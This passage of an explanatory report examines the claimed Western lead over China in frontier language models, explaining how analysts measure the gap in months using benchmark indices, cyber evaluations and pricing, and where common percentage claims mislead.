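# The Western lead in frontier language models over China and Russia, and what sustains it

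## What counts as a frontier language model and what a lead means

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models. The same model can answer a legal question or write software, and when its developer connects it to tools such as a web browser, it can work through a long task with little supervision. A frontier model is a general-purpose language model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Models don't stay at the frontier for long. GPT-4 was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is far behind today.

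"The West" in this debate means developers in the United States and allied democracies, though most of the firms at the frontier are American. Their nearest rivals are Chinese. Politicians, executives and analysts often say that the Western firms are ahead and will stay there, and that law and conscience slow them down but don't slow China and Russia. It is hard to judge either claim without knowing roughly how developers make these models and what the work costs.

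### Making and running a model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers, usually called weights or parameters, and the largest models have a trillion or more. The model acquires facts and skills through training, not from programmers writing them in. Training software compares the model's output with the output it should have given, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

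In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and trains it to predict each next token (a short word or a piece of a longer one). This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly.

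Post-training fixes that. Developers train the base model on examples of good answers, then by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. People can supply the scores by picking the answer they prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do the scoring by checking the answer or running tests on the program. Because nobody has to read each attempt when scoring is automatic, developers can use a great deal of computing power for this training.

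Developers have shifted computing power toward post-training. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. These figures are an outside firm's estimates and are partly projections. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), by two SemiAnalysis analysts, credits the major recent gains in capability to reinforcement learning. The international experts also found that progress since January 2025 had come more from post-training, and from extra computation while a model is answering, than from size alone.

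That last item is part of inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Newer models write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which helps on hard problems but makes each answer more expensive. Developers mostly charge by the token. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max at $1.50 and $4.50.

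Comparisons of list prices like these can mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they use for the same job. Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks*, gave an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model the same task of matching recordings to printed text. Anthropic's model was cheaper per output token but cost 21% more at its lowest setting and 80% more at a high one, because it produced 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The test was small and used a prompt written for the OpenAI model, so it doesn't show which model is better value, but differences in token use can also distort comparisons of American and Chinese prices.

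Computing power, or "compute", therefore matters in pre-training, post-training and serving customers. It matters at least as much in research and development, which the public seldom hears about. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data and unreleased models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took roughly 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending.

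Developers serve customers with the same stock of chips they use for research and training. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), even though its total had grown from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. A developer short of chips has to choose between trying fewer ideas, training less and turning customers away. But it can skip many of the failed experiments once another developer has shown what works. Denain and Wu looked for this saving in their figures for three companies. MiniMax's figures were consistent with it and Z.ai's were not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

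### Open-weight and closed models

Whoever has a copy of the weights has the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests through an app or a paid interface for programmers (an API). The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for download, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and the training code.

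Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this mainly as a safety problem, because users can remove the model's safeguards. It also affects national advantage. Publishing the weights gives every rival that level of capability on the same day, so no country can stay ahead with open-weight models alone.

The best American models are closed and many of the best-known Chinese ones are open-weight, but both countries have exceptions. OpenAI published open-weight models in 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed. The Beijing firm Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the model's weights eleven days later.

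Developers can also gain capability from closed models, though more slowly, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. They need only the outputs, which any customer can buy. Because it requires a stronger model to copy, distillation alone can bring a follower close to the frontier but cannot advance it.

### Four things people call "the lead"

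In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what it means to "lead in AI", on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. Much of the disagreement about who is winning arises because people define a lead differently without noticing. At least four definitions are in use.

A frontier model can mean the best model in existence, whether or not anybody outside the company can use it. In July 2025, for example, an experimental OpenAI model that the public could not buy solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. A lead in this sense matters most to strategists, but it is also the hardest to find evidence about, because outsiders know little about what developers run internally.

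Another is the best model on sale or, more broadly, the best near-frontier model that outsiders can use now, through an app, a paid interface or downloadable weights. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, but three days later US export controls (legal limits on supplying technology abroad) made it unavailable internationally until 1 July, although the model was as capable as before. Access can also be partial. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has vetted. Since testers can mostly test only the models they can access, published comparisons tend to be comparisons of products. They understate the American lead if American firms hold back finished models for longer than Chinese firms do, and overstate it if Chinese firms hold theirs back for longer.

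A lead can also be measured by share of users. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, quotes the definition of victory that David Sacks gave as White House AI adviser: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." By this standard, a cheap model that is good enough can beat a better one.

The last meaning of a lead is greater use of models in a country's economy and armed forces. Analysts disagree even about which side leads in this sense. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, distinguishes the ability to produce new advances from the ability to spread them through many industries, and finds China weak at spreading them. Kahl and Mitre worry that China may be better at this, pointing to its lead in installing industrial robots and its state-directed channel from commercial technology to the military. Parrack (2026), in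 *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, emphasizes compute, reasoning that whoever has more of it can run more AI workers in offices, factories and, if necessary, the military.

The claim that Western firms lead is mainly about who has the best model in existence and the best model on sale. Other kinds of lead may matter more. Kahl and Mitre think the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the wider contest, and they may be right. But popularity and adoption have separate causes, such as price and industrial policy, and anyone who counts all four kinds of lead at once can always find one in which the favoured side is behind. Qian calls the result the "but China" bundle: talent, electricity, data, downloads and factory robots, all cited together as proof that China is about to win, though several have little to do with who builds the strongest model.

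The gap between countries' strongest models is most naturally measured as a lag, the number of months between when the leading country reached a given level of capability and when the follower did. A lag describes a position on a given date, and the competition has no finish line, a point an article in Lawfare makes against comparing it to the space race. Model rankings are even more volatile. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because American firms had released newer models.

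### The two claims and where they came from

The first claim, which this report calls the lead claim, is that a few Western firms have the most capable models and will continue to have them. In November 2026, Dan Wang credited the United States with "the undisputed lead on AI models" in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Two months earlier, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile". Both can be right, because a lead can be unbroken and narrow. By Epoch AI's count, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. Showing that Western firms will stay ahead also requires identifying a cause of the lead that will last.

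The handicap claim is that laws and the scruples of companies and their staff hold Western developers back, while their authoritarian rivals have neither constraint. The claim is older than ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear of losing to China to 2017, when Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Within a year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would cause American firms to fall behind Chinese ones. In 2021, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt said that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation."

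The claim took its familiar form in the spring of 2023. On 29 March the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) quoted the technology investor Daniel Petre's response within a day: "Do you really think the Chinese are going to stop? Or the Russians?" Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of an industry-funded think tank, said in a statement carried by ITIF's *AI's Great "Pause" Debate* (2023) that a pause would let China gain an advantage. A week later, Eric Schmidt said it "will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). Senator Mike Rounds said in Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to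 AI systems* that a pause would create a disadvantage of six months to a year unless China could show that it was stopping too. In May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the Senate that regulation in general might slow American industry and let "China or somebody else" make faster progress.

Several of these speakers had a financial or political stake in the answer, which is a reason to check their claims but not to assume they were false. The speakers said little about the facts that would decide the matter. A six-month halt puts the leader behind only if the lead is shorter than six months and the follower can keep up its speed with nobody ahead to copy.

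Critics at the time disputed those two points. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken to thought their country's models were at least two or three years behind. They compared Chinese developers to a cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did, and added that Chinese firms already worked under much stricter rules than American ones. The estimate of two or three years now looks too high, since the gap in Epoch AI's later index never exceeds 14 months, but the point about stricter rules does not depend on it.

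Petre and Schmidt were talking about a total halt, which by definition delays development for as long as it lasts. The handicap claim as people now make it is about existing rules and scruples, such as a duty to report test results or a company's refusal of certain military work. Those might delay development by months, by days or not at all, and the case against a pause is no evidence either way. The pause argument continues in a new form. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 but favours one today, within the limits of the American lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump's answer to such proposals is that "whoever wins AI wins".

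### The order in which to check them

This report first measures the gap in months, on one scale for both countries, because without a gap there is nothing to explain. It then counts the firms that have a working frontier product, since a lead that rests on one company is more precarious than one that rests on four. Petre named Russia alongside China, so the report next checks whether the evidence supports grouping them. Finally, it covers the inputs (chips, talent, data and electricity) and the methods followers use to make do with less.

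The question of whether law and ethics handicap Western developers should come only after that. The handicap is the delay that rules and scruples impose on Western developers, minus the delay that the Chinese state imposes on its own. Neither the lead nor a change in it is enough to show whether a handicap exists. American firms could be ahead despite a handicap if their advantage in chips more than makes up for the delay, and copying could shrink their lead even if there were no handicap. The forecast has to come last because how long the lead will hold depends on which of these causes produces it.

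## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models

To calculate a lag in months, an evaluator needs each model's release date and scores for both countries' models on one scale. The dates are mostly easy to find, but a common scale is hard to build because no single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) stays useful for long. A benchmark can't separate good models once they all score 98%, and one hard enough for today's models would have given every 2023 model a score near zero. Evaluators therefore combine many benchmarks, using a method first developed for testing people.

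### One scale for many tests

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. A score of 60% on hard questions indicates more ability than 60% on easy ones, and a question is hard if able test-takers miss it. Because the two estimates depend on each other, a computer can search for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the answers. Test-takers don't all have to take the same test, as long as the tests overlap.

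CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. A model's odds of success, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their abilities.

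CAISI scores models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. In May 2026 it published scores of 800 for V4 Pro, then the newest model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, and 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task (3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5). If GPT-5.5 solves 90% of a set of equally hard tasks, its odds are 9 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are then 9 ÷ 12.5, or 0.72 to 1, so it solves 0.72 ÷ 1.72, or about 42%, of them.

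The same 460-point gap produces a different gap in success rates on other tasks. Where GPT-5.5 solves 99% of tasks, V4 should solve about 89%, and where GPT-5.5 solves half, V4 should solve about 7%. Easy tasks alone would therefore make the two models look nearly level. Each score also has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true ratio of the two models' odds of solving a task is probably between 10 and 16.

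The formula uses one number to represent the whole difference between two models, but the gap between real models varies from test to test. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one of CAISI's mathematics contests, but on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The 12.5 is an average over strengths and weaknesses, and it would change if CAISI chose other tests.

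### From points to months

That calculation doesn't use release dates, so CAISI estimated the lag separately, by finding the American model closest to V4 in overall performance. That was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, about eight months before V4. The 460-point gap is between V4 and GPT-5.5, which came out the same week.

Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks, using a method closely related to CAISI's. The ECI gives each benchmark both a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. Google DeepMind, an interested party, funded the paper that sets out the method, although Epoch AI owns and runs the index. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI, and the first version of GPT-4 scores about 126.

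The scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 give an estimate of the lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first American model on the list to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, five months earlier. No American model had scored exactly 151.6, so the estimate depends on which one K2.6 is compared with. Comparing it with GPT-5, which scored slightly lower, gives a lag of more than eight months. Epoch AI's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

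*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), describes three ways to deal with the jumps. Matching the Chinese model to the next higher-scoring American model gives the shortest lag, and matching it to the next lower-scoring one gives the longest. The third method draws a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measures the distance between the lines. For Kimi K3, which had a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 in July 2026, the lag was 4.4, 5.3 or 6.1 months, depending on the method.

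All three measure how long ago American models were where the Chinese model is now. People often want to know instead how long China will need to match today's best American model, which requires a forecast. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement in April 2026. A writer using the same index in the same week could therefore honestly have put China 4.4, 6 or 11 months behind.

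A gap in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't convert to months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models in early 2026 were eight points and four months behind the best closed ones. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about eight points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. When frontier models improve faster, a follower can fall further behind in points while staying the same number of months behind.

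### The gap from 2023 to the end of 2026

The gap was wide at first. In May 2023, the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported by The Next Web (2026). GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for even a third as long.

The gap was narrowest around January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* measures how long open-weight models take to match closed models' scores on 17 benchmarks. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 passed several of o1-preview's scores on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. This agrees with Epoch AI's finding that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

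*How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap grew after R1 on both public and private benchmarks, although many people seem to have assumed it would keep narrowing. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and rated it the best Chinese model to date, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, released in August.

Chinese firms released several stronger models in 2026. One was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing firm Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of six months, down from eight for V4.

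| Chinese model | Released | American match | Lag | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 4.3 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months | CAISI |
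| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, February and March 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |

Some of the drop from eight months to six probably comes from changes in the tests. In May, CAISI gave each of its five subject areas equal weight, so abstract reasoning, one of V4's weak spots, counted as much as three mathematics contests combined, even though CAISI ran only one abstract reasoning test on V4, ARC-AGI-2. The July assessment has no abstract reasoning test and has a new one on hacking. On the tests that both models took, GLM-5.2 was barely better than V4. For example, it scored 75% against V4's 74% on repairing real software, but 42% against 44% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites programs in another language. Such small differences seem unlikely to account for the full two months.

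Good general measurements are scarcer for the autumn of 2026. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, puts China six to seven months behind, based mainly on Epoch AI's average. Other figures from the autumn cover a single field or measure something other than months. Taken together, the figures since R1 suggest that the lag fluctuates without steadily narrowing or widening. It falls to four or five months after a strong Chinese release, then grows again when American firms release something better.

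### Why some sources find almost no gap

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Most newspapers repeated the figure of 2.7%, which comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the ByteDance model's score.

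That percentage has no meaning, because Arena's points work like chess ratings, in which only differences count and the zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the models would be the same, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. On the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100, which is a small but real advantage in what people like. But most people ask questions that both models can answer well, so their votes are weak evidence about tasks that only one model can do.

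Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also measures the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over a year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. By October it was 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model.

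This scale, at least, has a true zero, so the difference of 2.3 points can be expressed as about 3% of 83.4. But scores are capped at 100, and near the cap it is more informative to compare the points each model lost. Anthropic's model lost 16.6 and DeepSeek's lost 18.9, which is 14% more but still not a large gap.

The ceiling also distorts the trend. Suppose one model scores 60 out of 100 and its rival 51, a gap of 15%. A few months later their successors score 95 and 92, a gap of 3%. The rival has gone from losing 22% more points than the leader to losing 60% more, even though the gap is smaller. The fall from 15% to 3% that Bloomberg Intelligence reported may reflect real progress by Chinese firms, but part of it would happen on any test as scores neared the maximum.

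V4.1 Flash looks much weaker on harder work. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work that passes an attempt only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 10.8%, a later version of V4.1 Flash scored 1.2%, and Kimi K3 scored zero. Such a strict pass mark exaggerates differences between models, just as an easy test hides them. Several Western models also did badly, with one of Google's scoring 0.8% and the French firm Mistral's scoring zero. These results don't mean that American models are nine times better at tax. But a model can be 3% behind on one test and far behind on another, and both results can be accurate.

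### Public tests, private tests and developers' own figures

Anyone can download a public benchmark, so its questions, or close copies of them, can end up in a model's training data, which evaluators call contamination. This can happen by accident, because the questions spread across the web and developers may fail to filter them out. Developers can also train heavily on tasks that resemble a popular benchmark, and distillation may raise benchmark scores more than general ability. Private or held-out benchmarks, whose questions the owner withholds, reduce contamination and make it harder for the other two practices to inflate scores.

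*How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models in 2026 were four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open-weight models made little difference for the period since mid-2024. The paper also suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the gap is larger still on real work, because developers of closed models have more paying customers to learn from and less reason to aim for high benchmark scores.

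The private figure may be somewhat too high. OpenAI funded one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and the hosted versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. Evaluators also tend to test closed models more often, which gives those models more chances of a lucky early score. *How far behind are open models?* lists all of these as caveats to its own result. They probably don't explain a difference of four months, though nobody has measured their effect.

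Developers' own launch figures are the least reliable measure of the gap, mostly because developers pick the benchmarks. DeepSeek's V4 was about level with two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's set. CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's tests and got the same result, so the dispute is over the choice of benchmarks rather than the accuracy of the scores. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private PortBench benchmark. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or tool use, and none was a serious test of pure mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. American firms also choose which results to publish at launch, so their figures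 should be treated with the same caution.

### What moved on the Artificial Analysis index

Many news reports about the gap rely on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The firm tests models and averages their results using weights it sets by hand, and it revises the set of tests every few months. The gap between the leading American model and the best open-weight model, which was Chinese each time, fluctuated considerably in 2026.

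| When | Models compared | Gap in points | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 (60), DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 (44) | 16 | |
| July | Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 | 3 | new Chinese model |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (53), Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 (44) | 9 | new American models and revised tests |
| October, old tests | leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | new Chinese model |
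| October, new tests | Claude Opus 5.5 (58), Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | 12 | new tests |
| Late November | Claude Fable 5.2 (65), Kimi K3.1 Pro (47) | 18 | new American model |

The June figure depends on whether the lead includes models that were not on sale. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Fable 5 was unavailable at the time, and that the best American model on sale, Claude Opus 4.8, was only 12 points ahead. A month later, Kimi K3 scored within three points of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. From this index, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 lagged by about a month and a half, compared with roughly five months on the ECI. The lag was shorter partly because tool use and short coding jobs, which Kimi K3 was good at, made up 58% of the index.

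The gap grew from three points in July to nine in September. In the September results, reproduced by the newsletter The Code, Fable 5 scored 50 and Kimi K3 scored 44. The same two models had been three points apart in July, so about half of the increase came from the revision of the tests. The other half came from newer American models that scored 53.

The measured gap depends on which tests are used, as the October change to the Artificial Analysis index shows most clearly. The new edition, introduced on 27 October, gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or held-out answers. The gap grew from three points to 12, though the models themselves had not changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro did especially badly on scientific research tasks in a command-line environment, scoring 34% against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, but it had the highest score of any model on another of the nine tests, also run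 in a command line.

A point on the new edition isn't the same size as a point on the old one, so the 12-point gap can't be applied directly to earlier results. The change in the gap fits the pattern in which Chinese models do worse on questions they can't have seen. But the new tests are also harder, and harder tests widen the gaps between models whether or not any of them have seen the questions. The October figures can't separate these two effects.

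The gap widened by six points between October and November because Anthropic released a better model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. The leading score had risen by seven points since October, while K3.1 Pro had gained one. The article links the autumn widening to tighter chip supply in China, which might slow the next Chinese models but can't have lowered the score of one already on the list.

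### Hacking skills, and a common misreading

Governments care particularly about how well models can break into computer systems, and they test this separately. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main exercises. In the first, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of its own choice on the target. The strongest American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

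The second exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. Even one success in ten matters for security, although the simulated network had no defenders. The assessment is preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on the Chrome exercise, so its margin of error is wider than for other models.

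The report gives no lag in months for Kimi K3, but others have calculated one for earlier and later models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index.

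Tom's Hardware misreported that last figure as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI had measured only hacking skills, and the lag is counted from whichever older closed model scored about the same as GLM-5.3, not from Claude Opus 5.5. The mistake is easy to miss because six or seven months is also a reasonable estimate of the general lag. But the two lags can differ. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, was six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

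### Open-weight models and unreleased models

The Epoch AI study also compared open-weight models with closed ones, which differs from comparing China with America because each country has models of both kinds. In 2023 and early 2024, the gap was noticeably wider for Chinese open-weight models alone than for open-weight models in general. Since then the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, and the two comparisons have given similar results.

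The open-weight gap and the Chinese gap can still differ. When Artificial Analysis published its October edition, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The open-weight gap was 12 points if that model was included, but 26 if only models with downloadable weights were counted. China was 12 points behind in either case. Epoch AI's open-weight lag of four months and its Chinese lag of seven don't contradict each other, since the four months cover early 2026 and the seven are an average that includes the wide gap of 2023.

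Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because evaluators date a level of capability from the day a developer announces or sells a model. According to company documentation cited by scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though that may not have been the finished version. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and began selling Claude Fable 5, which has a similar ECI score, on 9 June. If a Chinese firm released an equally good model on 24 February 2027, its lag would be eight and a half months counting from the sale of Fable 5, or a year counting from the first use of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic.

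ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because, it argues, American firms hold their best models back for months while Chinese firms tend to rush theirs out. The figure is a personal estimate, and outsiders know even less about Chinese firms' internal models than about American ones. Adding to the lead seems right, but the correct amount could easily be one month or four.

### Objections to CAISI's method

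CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the US government has an obvious interest in its results. Its first DeepSeek study, in 2025, found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and the title of the announcement included the words "shortcomings and risks". A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* raised the suspicion of bias, writing that American models do best on benchmarks that only the American government can run, but favoured the explanation that DeepSeek had tuned V4 for public tests. Evaluators can also bias a result unintentionally if they fix faults in the set-up for familiar models but overlook them for others. A Chinese evaluator might reach the opposite result for the same reason.

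The objection is fair, and it can't be fully answered for PortBench until outsiders can inspect the benchmark. But several facts count against deliberate bias. CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it used the settings that DeepSeek recommended. It also published findings favorable to Chinese firms, including that V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world. *How far behind are open models?* used eight private benchmarks, only one of which (ARC-AGI-2) was also in CAISI's test of V4, and found a gap of eight to ten months, if anything larger than CAISI's.

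A more technical complaint is that token limits can stop a model that thinks at length before it finishes a task it would eventually have completed. CAISI limits how many tokens a model may use on each task, and the joint British and American test stopped each attempt on the simulated network at 100 million. Whether these limits are unfair depends on what the test is meant to measure. An attacker with enough money can let a model run past them, but for most users a model that needs twice as many tokens is worse. CAISI says its software engineering scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and token budgets.

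Others object to using a single scale at all. *General capability*, an essay on the subject, compares the ECI to IQ. The size of each step depends on the statistical model's assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 needn't be the same amount of progress as one from 150 to 160. This is a strong argument against treating points as quantities of intelligence. It is a weaker argument against measuring a lag, which only requires the scale to put models in roughly the right order. Lags are still affected, because a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in abstract reasoning has no single right place in that order. For April 2026, CAISI's tests put DeepSeek's best model eight months behind, and Epoch AI's put Moonshot's about five months behind. There is no neutral way to choose between these estimates, so a range of five to eight months is a better answer than either.

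### How to read a new claim about the gap

1. Look for the unit. If the claim is a percentage, find the two scores behind it and compare the points each model lost. If the scores are Elo or Arena ratings, ignore the percentage and convert the difference into a rate of wins.
2. If it is a lag, find the older American model that the Chinese one matched, and subtract the dates yourself. A claim that names no such model may be a forecast or a trend line.
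3. Check what the evaluator tested and which models took part. A result for hacking, coding or open-weight models needs that label wherever it is repeated.
4. See who chose the tests and whether developers could have seen the questions. Launch-week figures deserve the most suspicion, and it's usually worth waiting a few weeks for a private test.
5. If the gap has suddenly changed, compare the same two models before and after. If their gap has moved as well, the tests changed.
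6. Allow a month or two either way, and remember that the best American model may not be on the list.

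## Which firms have a working frontier product

The count below includes a firm only if it trained its own model, outsiders can use that model now, and the model scores within a stated distance of the best one on sale.

Companies that build on somebody else's model therefore don't count. The American coding platform Cursor sells Composer 2, which it built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Models that only a few customers can get don't count either. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A firm can also drop down the list suddenly, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

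The distances below are measured in points on the latest edition of Artificial Analysis's index. The last column shows where each firm's best model ranks on a separate test of office work.

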